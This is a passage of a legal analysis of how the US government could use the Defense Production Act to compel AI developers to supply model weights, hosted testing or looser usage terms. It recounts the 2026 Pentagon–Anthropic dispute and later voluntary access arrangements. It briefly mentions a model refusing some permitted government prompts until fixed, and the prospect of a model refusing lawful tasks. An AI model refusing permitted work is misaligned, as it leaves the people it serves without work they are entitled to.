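The developer might also offer hosted testing instead of a copy. The agency would then find it harder to show that it needs a copy, which could matter later in court. But running the tests would weaken any later refusal to host them.

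### Directives and appeals

If the agency persists, Commerce can issue a directive. *Directives*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, provides no grounds for rejecting a directive and no deadline for deciding whether to accept it, so the directive itself would presumably set the delivery date.

The developer could then ask for an adjustment or exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, as of February 2026, Commerce's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security has 25 working days to respond. If the office denies the request, the developer has 45 days to appeal to the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, who may grant an informal hearing and must decide within "a reasonable time."

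Neither step suspends the directive unless Commerce agrees in writing. If the directive required delivery in seven days, the office could meet its own deadline and still respond four weeks after delivery was due. The most important part of the request would therefore be the plea for interim relief. Commerce sometimes offers such relief. Its August 2026 order on battery and tungsten scrap provides for temporary licenses while a company's request is pending, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

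The developer probably does not have to finish this process before suing. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a company suing a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies act, must first appeal within the agency only if a statute or rule requires it. A rule can impose that requirement only if it also suspends the agency's decision during the appeal. Under DPAS, a company "may" appeal, and the directive stays in force during the appeal.

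### Fines, prison and injunctions

Willful disobedience carries a maximum penalty under section 103 of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

The maximum fine is probably higher than the figure in section 103. A general sentencing law, section 3571 of title 18, allows fines of up to $200,000 for a company and $100,000 for an individual for a misdemeanor of this class. It overrides a lower figure unless the law defining the crime expressly exempts the offense, which section 103 does not. It also allows a fine of twice the gain or loss from the crime. Still, $200,000 is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

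Prison matters more because only people can serve a sentence. According to CustomsMobile, DPAS forbids anyone to "solicit, influence or permit another person" to disobey the Act or an official action. A chief executive who told engineers not to transfer the weights could therefore be prosecuted personally, and perhaps directors who voted to refuse could be too. The company might pay their lawyers and even their fines, but an executive might reasonably decide not to risk a criminal record over one model.

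Prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was willful, which in federal criminal law usually means the defendant knew it was unlawful. A lawyer's opinion that section 101 did not authorize the order would help the defense, but not reliably. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of the law can defeat a charge of willfulness, but a considered belief that the law is invalid cannot. An executive would claim to have misunderstood section 101, and prosecutors would answer that the executive understood the order and decided it was invalid.

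A developer also could not easily claim that it broke the rules by accident. If Commerce decides that a violation was inadvertent, it can tell the company in writing what to correct. It may then treat a failure to make the correction as willful.

A conviction would punish the refusal without producing the weights, so the government might prefer an injunction. Section 706 lets it ask a federal court to enforce the Act, and provides that an injunction or other order "shall be granted without bond" if the government shows a violation. The Attorney General controls all litigation under the Act, so neither Commerce nor the Defense Department could take the developer to court without the Justice Department.

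The words "shall be granted" do not necessarily require a judge to issue an injunction. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court held that almost the same wording in a World War II price control law still let judges decide whether an injunction was appropriate. A judge would also have to consider whether the order for weights was lawful, since refusing an invalid order does not violate the Act.

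Disobeying an injunction could cost far more than the fines in the Act. In 2023 a federal judge penalized Twitter for missing a deadline to hand over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant. The penalty started at $50,000 a day, doubled daily, and totaled $350,000 after three days. If it had kept doubling, ten days of refusal would have cost about $51 million. A judge can also jail people for contempt until they comply.

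If the Act expires on December 11, 2026, the government can still prosecute earlier violations, because section 706(b) allows cases over offenses committed before any authority under the Act ends. A developer that ignored a directive due on December 9 could face charges in 2027. One that received a DO order on December 7 would be in a much better position, because its time to answer would not have run out when the Act expired.

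### The Selective Service Act

The government has a harsher power to obtain goods for the armed forces. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the President place a compulsory order with anyone who operates a "plant, mine, or other facility" that can produce the articles or materials he wants. Congress must have authorized their purchase exclusively for the armed forces, or for the nuclear program then run by the Atomic Energy Commission. The government must tell the company that it is placing the order under this section.

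Willful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both, and the section expressly covers a company's officers. Commerce listed these figures in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* (2020), but the May 2025 text refers to the statute instead. The Energy Department's parallel rule still listed them in January 2025, according to FindLaw. The general sentencing law would probably raise the maximum fine here too, to as much as $500,000 for a company.

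If a company refuses to fill the order, the President may also take immediate possession of its facility and have a government agency run it to produce what he ordered. The government must pay fair and just compensation. This power does not expire with the Defense Production Act.

The section would be hard to apply to AI, however. It covers "articles or materials" but not services, so it would not support an order for hosted testing. A civilian office such as CAISI could not use it to evaluate models for the public's protection. The Defense Department could try to use it to obtain weights, but would have to show that they are an article the developer produces and that Congress authorized buying them exclusively for the armed forces.

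Seizing a facility might not get the government the weights either. The President may seize only a facility belonging to the company that refused, and many developers keep their weights in cloud providers' data centers. Even if the developer owned the data center, officials who seized it might still need encryption keys and help from staff. They would also have to explain how copying an existing file counted as "production." When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, his lawyers did not rely on this section, and the Supreme Court noted that the government admitted it had not met the conditions of the seizure laws then in force.

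### Going to court before delivery

Rozenshtein, citing Charlie Bullock, thinks a developer would most likely comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately seek a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and can be extended, while the judge considers a preliminary injunction that could last until the end of the case.

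Complying under protest works well for hosted testing, since the developer can start the tests, sue, and stop them if it wins. It works badly for weights because delivering them gives the government everything it ordered. A developer that wanted to keep its weights would need a restraining order before the delivery date, and should probably file on the day it received the directive. If it sued as soon as the first rated order arrived, the government could argue that Commerce had not yet required anything the developer couldn't refuse.

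The developer's main claim would be that the order exceeds section 101, with the First Amendment in support if the government also wanted changes to the model. It would sue the officials carrying out the order, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the APA. It could also claim:

- that the government broke its own rules, for example by supporting a program no authorized official had approved, or by ordering more than it needed
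- that Commerce acted arbitrarily, for example by failing to explain why hosted testing would not be enough
- that officials issued the order to punish the company for something it had said

Retaliation would be hard to prove from an order that looked routine. But a federal judge in California found that the Defense Department retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism when it designated the company a supply chain risk, and that it was not responding to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The department had used a different legal power, so the judge did not rule directly on section 101.

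The government might argue that an accepted order is a contract and that the whole case therefore belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, where the developer could generally win only money. In April 2025 the Supreme Court provisionally sided with the government on a similar argument about canceled education grants, in *Department of Education v. California*. A developer would therefore be safer suing before it accepted any order.

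### The exemption from ordinary rulemaking

Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before they issue a binding one. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under that law from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that contains this requirement. It substitutes a similar requirement, with at least 30 days for comment, but an agency can skip this process for a temporary regulation if it finds urgent and compelling circumstances.

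The August 2026 scrap order shows how quickly Commerce can bind companies. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Commerce issued the order on August 4 as a temporary final rule and set November 4 as the deadline for comments. The export restrictions took effect on August 27, ten weeks before that deadline.

The exemption could matter a great deal before Commerce issued a directive to a developer. If Commerce expected the developer to refuse on the ground that it did not supply weights, Commerce might first issue a temporary rule removing that ground. The developer could argue that Commerce had no urgent reason to skip public comment. It could also cite section 101(d), added by Congress in 2009, which requires the rules on priorities and allocations to follow the APA's ordinary procedure. A court would have to reconcile the two sections. The exemption would matter little in a lawsuit over the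 directive itself, because a directive to one developer is not a regulation and needs no public comment anyway.

The exemption does not prevent a court from reviewing the order, because it covers sections 551 to 559 of title 5, and the provisions on judicial review begin at section 701.

### How far a court would defer

Section 101 covers orders that the President "deems necessary or appropriate" for national defense. The Supreme Court considered similar wording in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), where a law let the CIA's director dismiss an employee whenever he should "deem" it necessary or advisable. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act did not let judges review that decision, though the employee could still bring constitutional claims. A judge would probably be just as reluctant to decide whether the military needed to test a particular model.

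Courts must interpret section 101 themselves. Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they may not accept an agency's reading of a statute just because the text is unclear. Commerce could expect deference on why weights would help the armed forces, but much less on whether "acceptance" covers a product the developer has never sold. The developer's best course is therefore to contest the statute's meaning and concede, at least for the sake of argument, that the tests would be useful.

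### Why a copy is hard to take back

To get a preliminary injunction, the developer must show that it is likely to win, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would be in the public interest. The Supreme Court stated this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), when it lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training. The Court gave great weight to statements by Navy officers that the limits would harm readiness. The government would submit similar statements about AI.

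Once officials have the weights, they can copy them to other machines, share them with contractors or retrain them. A judge who later ruled for the developer could order the government to delete every copy, but the developer could not easily check that the government had complied. Deletion also would not erase what engineers had learned from studying the model. If someone had stolen the weights in the meantime, deleting the government's copies would accomplish little.

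Courts have faced this problem with documents. In *Providence Journal Co. v. FBI* (1979), a federal appeals court suspended an order to release records while the FBI appealed, because release would have permanently destroyed their confidentiality. The government would argue that case is different because the records were going to a newspaper, while a developer's weights might go to a secure military network.

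The government could also cite *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992) to argue that delivery is reversible. The Internal Revenue Service had already obtained tapes the church was trying to protect, and the Supreme Court held that the church could continue its appeal because a court could still order the government to return or destroy its copies. But the Court called this only a partial remedy, which supports a developer's request to stop delivery before it happens. The holding also helps a developer that has already delivered its weights, because it can keep suing.

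The government's best argument is probably that the developer could sue for compensation, because courts do not usually regard a loss as irreparable if the owner can recover its value afterward. The developer would reply that nobody can reliably estimate what an unrestricted copy is worth, and that compensation does not restore control over a dangerous model. If the order exceeds the statute, the developer can also argue that the government had no right to buy the weights at any price.

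The developer's offer of hosted testing would strengthen its case for delaying delivery. If the government can test the model on the developer's machines during the lawsuit, waiting a few more weeks for a copy does the government little harm, while delivery could harm the developer permanently. This argument fails if the military urgently needs to run the model on a network with no outside connection. A judge might then look for a compromise, such as putting an encrypted copy on a government machine while the court controls the key.

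An order for hosted testing alone would be much harder to block, because the testing is temporary, the weights stay where they are, and the developer can calculate the cost of the computing time. To block it, the developer would need to show some further harm, such as a delay to a major training run that money could not make up for.

### Liability for complying

A developer that obeys an order may face lawsuits from others. Hosted testing could interrupt service to paying customers, and delivering weights could break a promise of exclusivity to a cloud company. Section 707 protects the developer from liability for acts that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, this protection applies even if a court later holds the order invalid. The Act therefore makes obeying a legally doubtful order much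 safer than refusing it.

The leading case on this protection is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). Eastern had ordered about 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft, which later merged into McDonnell Douglas. During the Vietnam War, about 90 of them arrived late, by an average of about 80 days. The manufacturer blamed military orders that had taken priority for parts and labor. Officials had often obtained this priority through informal requests rather than formal ratings. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million.

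The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the verdict and ordered a new trial. It held that the manufacturer's protection did not depend on formal ratings, because the government had a settled policy of asking for cooperation before compelling it. An AI developer that delayed customers' work after an informal request from the Defense Department could rely on this reasoning, at least in the Fifth Circuit.

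A developer would still have to prove that the request caused the delay. If it was already short of processors, it could not blame every outage on government tests, so it would need good records of what the tests displaced. Handing over weights after a phone call would be riskier. The informal requests in *Eastern* concerned the order in which a manufacturer did its work, and a court might not extend the ruling to a developer that disclosed a secret it had promised to protect.

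In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 does not entitle contractors to reimbursement from the government for settling third-party claims. Hercules and another company, Wm. T. Thompson, had made Agent Orange for the military under contracts backed by the Defense Production Act. Veterans who blamed the herbicide for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, which settled for $180 million in 1984. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of this and Thompson about $3.1 million, and both asked the government to reimburse them.

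The Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that section 707 "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity." The section gives a company a defense in court but does not make the government pay if the company settles or loses. The Justice Department had argued that it protects companies only against claims by customers whose orders they delayed, but the Court did not decide that question.

This leaves a serious gap in protection for developers ordered to hand over weights. Suppose thieves stole the government's copy and used it to attack a hospital, and the hospital sued the developer for building a dangerous model. The developer would argue that the harm resulted indirectly from complying with the order. If a court adopted the Justice Department's narrow reading, section 707 would not apply, and under *Hercules* the developer could not count on the government to cover its losses. Section 707 also could not stop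 a foreign court from enforcing its own country's contract or privacy law.

A developer could ask for the order to include an express promise of indemnity. The Antideficiency Act normally bars such open-ended promises, but Public Law 85-804 lets the Defense Department and some other agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. The developer would have to negotiate this before delivery, while the government still needs something from it.

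## The 2026 threat against Anthropic and the power as leverage

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Three days later, the administration banned the company from federal work instead. The threat is the closest the government is known to have come to using section 101 on an AI developer, and it offers some evidence on whether the power can win concessions without an order.

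### February 24 to 27

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest account of the dispute in her August 27 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers, since March 2025. That fall, the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. They traded draft contract language from December 4 until March 4.

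On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or, he warned, the department might invoke the Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

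Amodei refused on Thursday, February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

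Neither man mentioned the Act in his post, but Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out, with "major civil and criminal consequences." The Act carries criminal penalties, so he may have had it in mind. Using section 101 to order Anthropic to keep supplying Claude Gov for six months on its existing terms would also have been much easier than using it as Hegseth had threatened, because Anthropic already sold that service. But Amodei had offered to keep the models available for as long as the department needed them, so no order was necessary.

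### Why each side held its position

Anthropic had a different reason for each of its two restrictions. Amodei thought that current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of a person's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not have addressed his concern.

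The Pentagon held that the law and the military chain of command, not a supplier, should set the limits. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let a company object to individual uses. He also cited a claim, which Amodei denied, that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later told the court that in December Anthropic had suggested the department could call it in real time to request an exception. An officer planning an operation would understandably find that arrangement unacceptable.

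### Terms of use, changes to the model and weights

Accounts differ on what the government would have used the Act to obtain. Judge Lin describes a threat to compel the same services without the restrictions, which would be a change of terms. Amodei wrote that the aim was "to force the safeguards' removal." Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) refers to guardrails on how customers can use Claude. A senior defense official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards, which could have required retraining. Rozenshtein thinks the government's legal position depends on which of these it demanded.

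The court record better fits a dispute over contract terms. The restrictions on the department existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used its models. Anthropic could have lifted them by deleting two clauses, without changing the model files or the machines they ran on.

Retraining might still have come up later, because a model can refuse a request that its contract allows. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners helped fix the problem. If Claude Gov had refused a lawful military task, the department would have wanted the model changed as well as the contract.

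No demand for model weights or safety testing appears in the court's findings, Amodei's statement or the press accounts of the February meeting. Hegseth insisted on Friday that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose." In context, he was talking about what the military could use the models for, although "unrestricted access" read alone could include a copy of the weights.

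The department also had less need of model weights or testing access than a civilian testing office would. Anthropic supplied its models to the department or to a prime contractor, and could not access, alter or shut down the models after deployment. The department and outside cloud providers tested each new model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it. The department could therefore already run and test the models itself, though these facts don't establish who held the weights or whether officials could inspect them.

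The February threat is therefore evidence of how officials might use section 101 against contract restrictions on an existing product, but it is little evidence of whether they would use it to obtain a copy of the model.

Anthropic would have had grounds to contest even the narrower demand. The more plausible ground was that the department would not meet the company's regular terms. A defense consultant suggested another to Axios, that Anthropic was supplying custom software for sensitive government uses, not the kind of commercial product the Act covers. That argument looks weak, because the DPAS exception depends on whether a company supplies an item, not on whether the item is commercial, and Anthropic had supplied Claude Gov for almost a year.

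### Essential and a risk at the same time

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory," since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (2026), Endrias and Rozenshtein called the reversal "DPA whiplash." They argued that the government could hardly find it necessary to exclude a product it had treated as indispensable a few days earlier. They also cited a Wall Street Journal report that U.S. strikes in Iran used Anthropic's technology hours after Trump announced the ban.

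Judge Lin accepted this reasoning. She treated the threat to invoke the Act as one of several signs that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models, along with a March 4 email in which Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The threat became evidence against the government in a case about a different law. An agency that threatens a developer with section 101 now has to consider that the threat could be used against it in court if it later wants to exclude the same company.

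The government's best answer is that both threats addressed the same dependence. If the military relies on a model whose maker can limit its use, officials can either take away the maker's power to set limits or stop relying on the model. Before the February 24 meeting, a defense official told Axios that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now." That need would make a supplier's veto dangerous. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty when a vendor of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who opposed the designation, also accept that such a vendor can become a single point of failure.

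The text of the Act also supports the government's position, because Section 101(a) does not require anyone to find that a company or its product is essential. The President could therefore reasonably use it to order a useful product from a supplier he distrusts.

This answer explains why the department might want to control Claude or replace it, but not the claim that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models. If the department really feared sabotage, it would have been foolish to force Anthropic to keep supplying it. In court, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI system.

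A second court sided with the government. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided D.C. Circuit panel on September 25 upheld the department's decision to also exclude Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, as Frazier explains in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026). On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree.

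Neither lawsuit tested an order under section 101, but an earlier ruling in the second one suggests how a court might treat such an order in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict," as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts could be similarly reluctant to intervene if a developer tried to block delivery of its weights.

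### How a threat can work without an order

A developer may have good reason to take a legally doubtful threat seriously. Suppose an agency asks a developer to run voluntary tests that would cost $5 million. The developer thinks that refusing carries a 20% chance of an order for its weights, that courts would uphold the order 30% of the time, and that delivery would cost it $500 million. The expected loss from refusing is 0.2 × 0.3 × $500 million, or $30 million, before legal fees. The developer would do better to run the tests, even though it expects to win in court.

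If the Supreme Court had ruled that section 101 never covers unsold weights, the threat in this example would give the government no leverage. The government therefore benefits from leaving the question open. It also has a reason to avoid litigating its weakest case, because one loss would weaken the same threat against every other developer.

This kind of calculation was at most part of Anthropic's reasoning. The company told the court that giving up the two restrictions would contradict its deeply held values, an objection that is hard to measure in money. It was also negotiating in public, so giving in to an ultimatum would have hurt its reputation somewhat with employees and customers.

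The threat failed as leverage against Anthropic. The company kept both restrictions, and the government did not carry out the threat. Other developers might conclude that officials were bluffing about the Act, but they also saw a company banned after it refused. Within about a day of the ban, OpenAI announced a contract for classified work with the Pentagon. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that OpenAI claimed three limits of its own, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, though commentators disputed how much those limits restrained the department. The timing doesn't show that the Act influenced OpenAI, since Axios had reported before the ban that the Pentagon was already speeding up talks with OpenAI and Google.

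The administration apparently never explained why it set the Act aside, but procedure may have been part of the reason. If the department had sent Anthropic a rated order on February 27, the company would normally have had at least two weeks to answer, and it could then have refused. A designation took effect immediately and needed no answer. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic publicly, and a designation suited that aim too.

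The courts did not rule out using the Act either. When Judge Lin first blocked the ban and the designation on March 26, she left the government free to take any lawful action it could have taken before Trump's post, which would include a valid order under section 101.

A company that gives in to a threat also loses some protections that an order would provide. An informal request has no required delivery date, no rule on prices and no written refusal for Commerce to review. The developer may also struggle to identify a decision it can challenge in court. It might still have a defense against customers whose work it delayed, if a court followed the *Eastern Air Lines* decision on informal military requests.

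### Access by agreement after February

By April, Anthropic was giving the government early access to a new model without being ordered to. On April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The court found that Anthropic briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei discussed further collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were beginning to deploy the model. The government was still defending the designation in court at the time.

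Trump made early access a policy on June 2, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director would decide which models qualified, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The framework would protect confidentiality and intellectual property, but the order does not specify whether the government would receive weights or use a hosted model.

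This is close to the hosted testing of an unreleased model that the government would have trouble compelling under section 101. Trump ruled out reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that he did not compel companies to share information about their latest models. But he preserved all of agencies' existing legal powers, so an agency that failed to get access through the framework could still try a rated order.

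In *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), Constantin relayed a CNBC report that the government, through a program called Gold Eagle, had begun approving who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies themselves had previously chosen the participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. The White House called participation in Gold Eagle voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed that it was voluntary in practice.

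If the sources are right, the government used pressure to get something resembling an allocation, without having to meet the conditions for an allocation order.

On September 29 the White House announced a further executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with those companies instead of regulating them. His remark suggests cooperation but doesn't establish the order's legal authority. Even if the accord relied on the Defense Production Act, it would not have to rely on section 101, because section 708 separately lets the President arrange voluntary agreements among companies.

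Two weeks later, the administration still had not published the release framework, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). It was unclear which models the framework covered, or whether developers that joined could still share their models with foreign governments. Conner's title describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Until the text is published, a developer outside the arrangement cannot easily tell what the government would ask of it, or what would happen if it declined.

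### Export controls

In October, Michael, by then a member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force, openly threatened companies that did not cooperate. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that he would use a range of executive tools, including export controls, to check their behavior. He did not announce any new controls.

Section 101 can make a developer supply something to the government. Export controls can only stop it from supplying a model to customers abroad, so they can't directly produce a copy of the weights. They can still be the stronger threat, because losing foreign customers could cost a developer billions of dollars in sales, far more than the Act's fines, even if it has broken no law.

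The two powers can also overlap. Officials who wanted to limit exports of AI models could conceivably try an allocation order, as Commerce did for battery and tungsten scrap in August. They would first have to show a supply problem.

### What the choice of tools shows

No known public official document uses section 101 to require an AI developer to deliver weights, provide testing or drop its usage restrictions. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act, but the actions Anthropic challenged in court relied on procurement powers and presidential directives. In the June order, Trump cited only the Constitution and the laws of the United States, without naming the Act. The unpublished framework could refer to the Act, but a voluntary arrangement would not need to.

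The government's preference for other tools is weak evidence that section 101 would fail. Officials had little reason to force companies that were already granting access, and in Anthropic's case they could turn to competitors. They may also have doubted their legal position, but nothing they have published confirms it. By the end of September, a federal appeals court had upheld one of the designations against Anthropic, which gave officials stronger leverage than an untested threat. If that ruling stands, a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms may worry more about exclusion from military work than about a rated order.

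However, a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon or its contractors could ignore the threat of exclusion. If officials urgently wanted to examine such a company's model, they would have to rely on persuasion, export controls or section 101, and only section 101 could require the company to provide anything.
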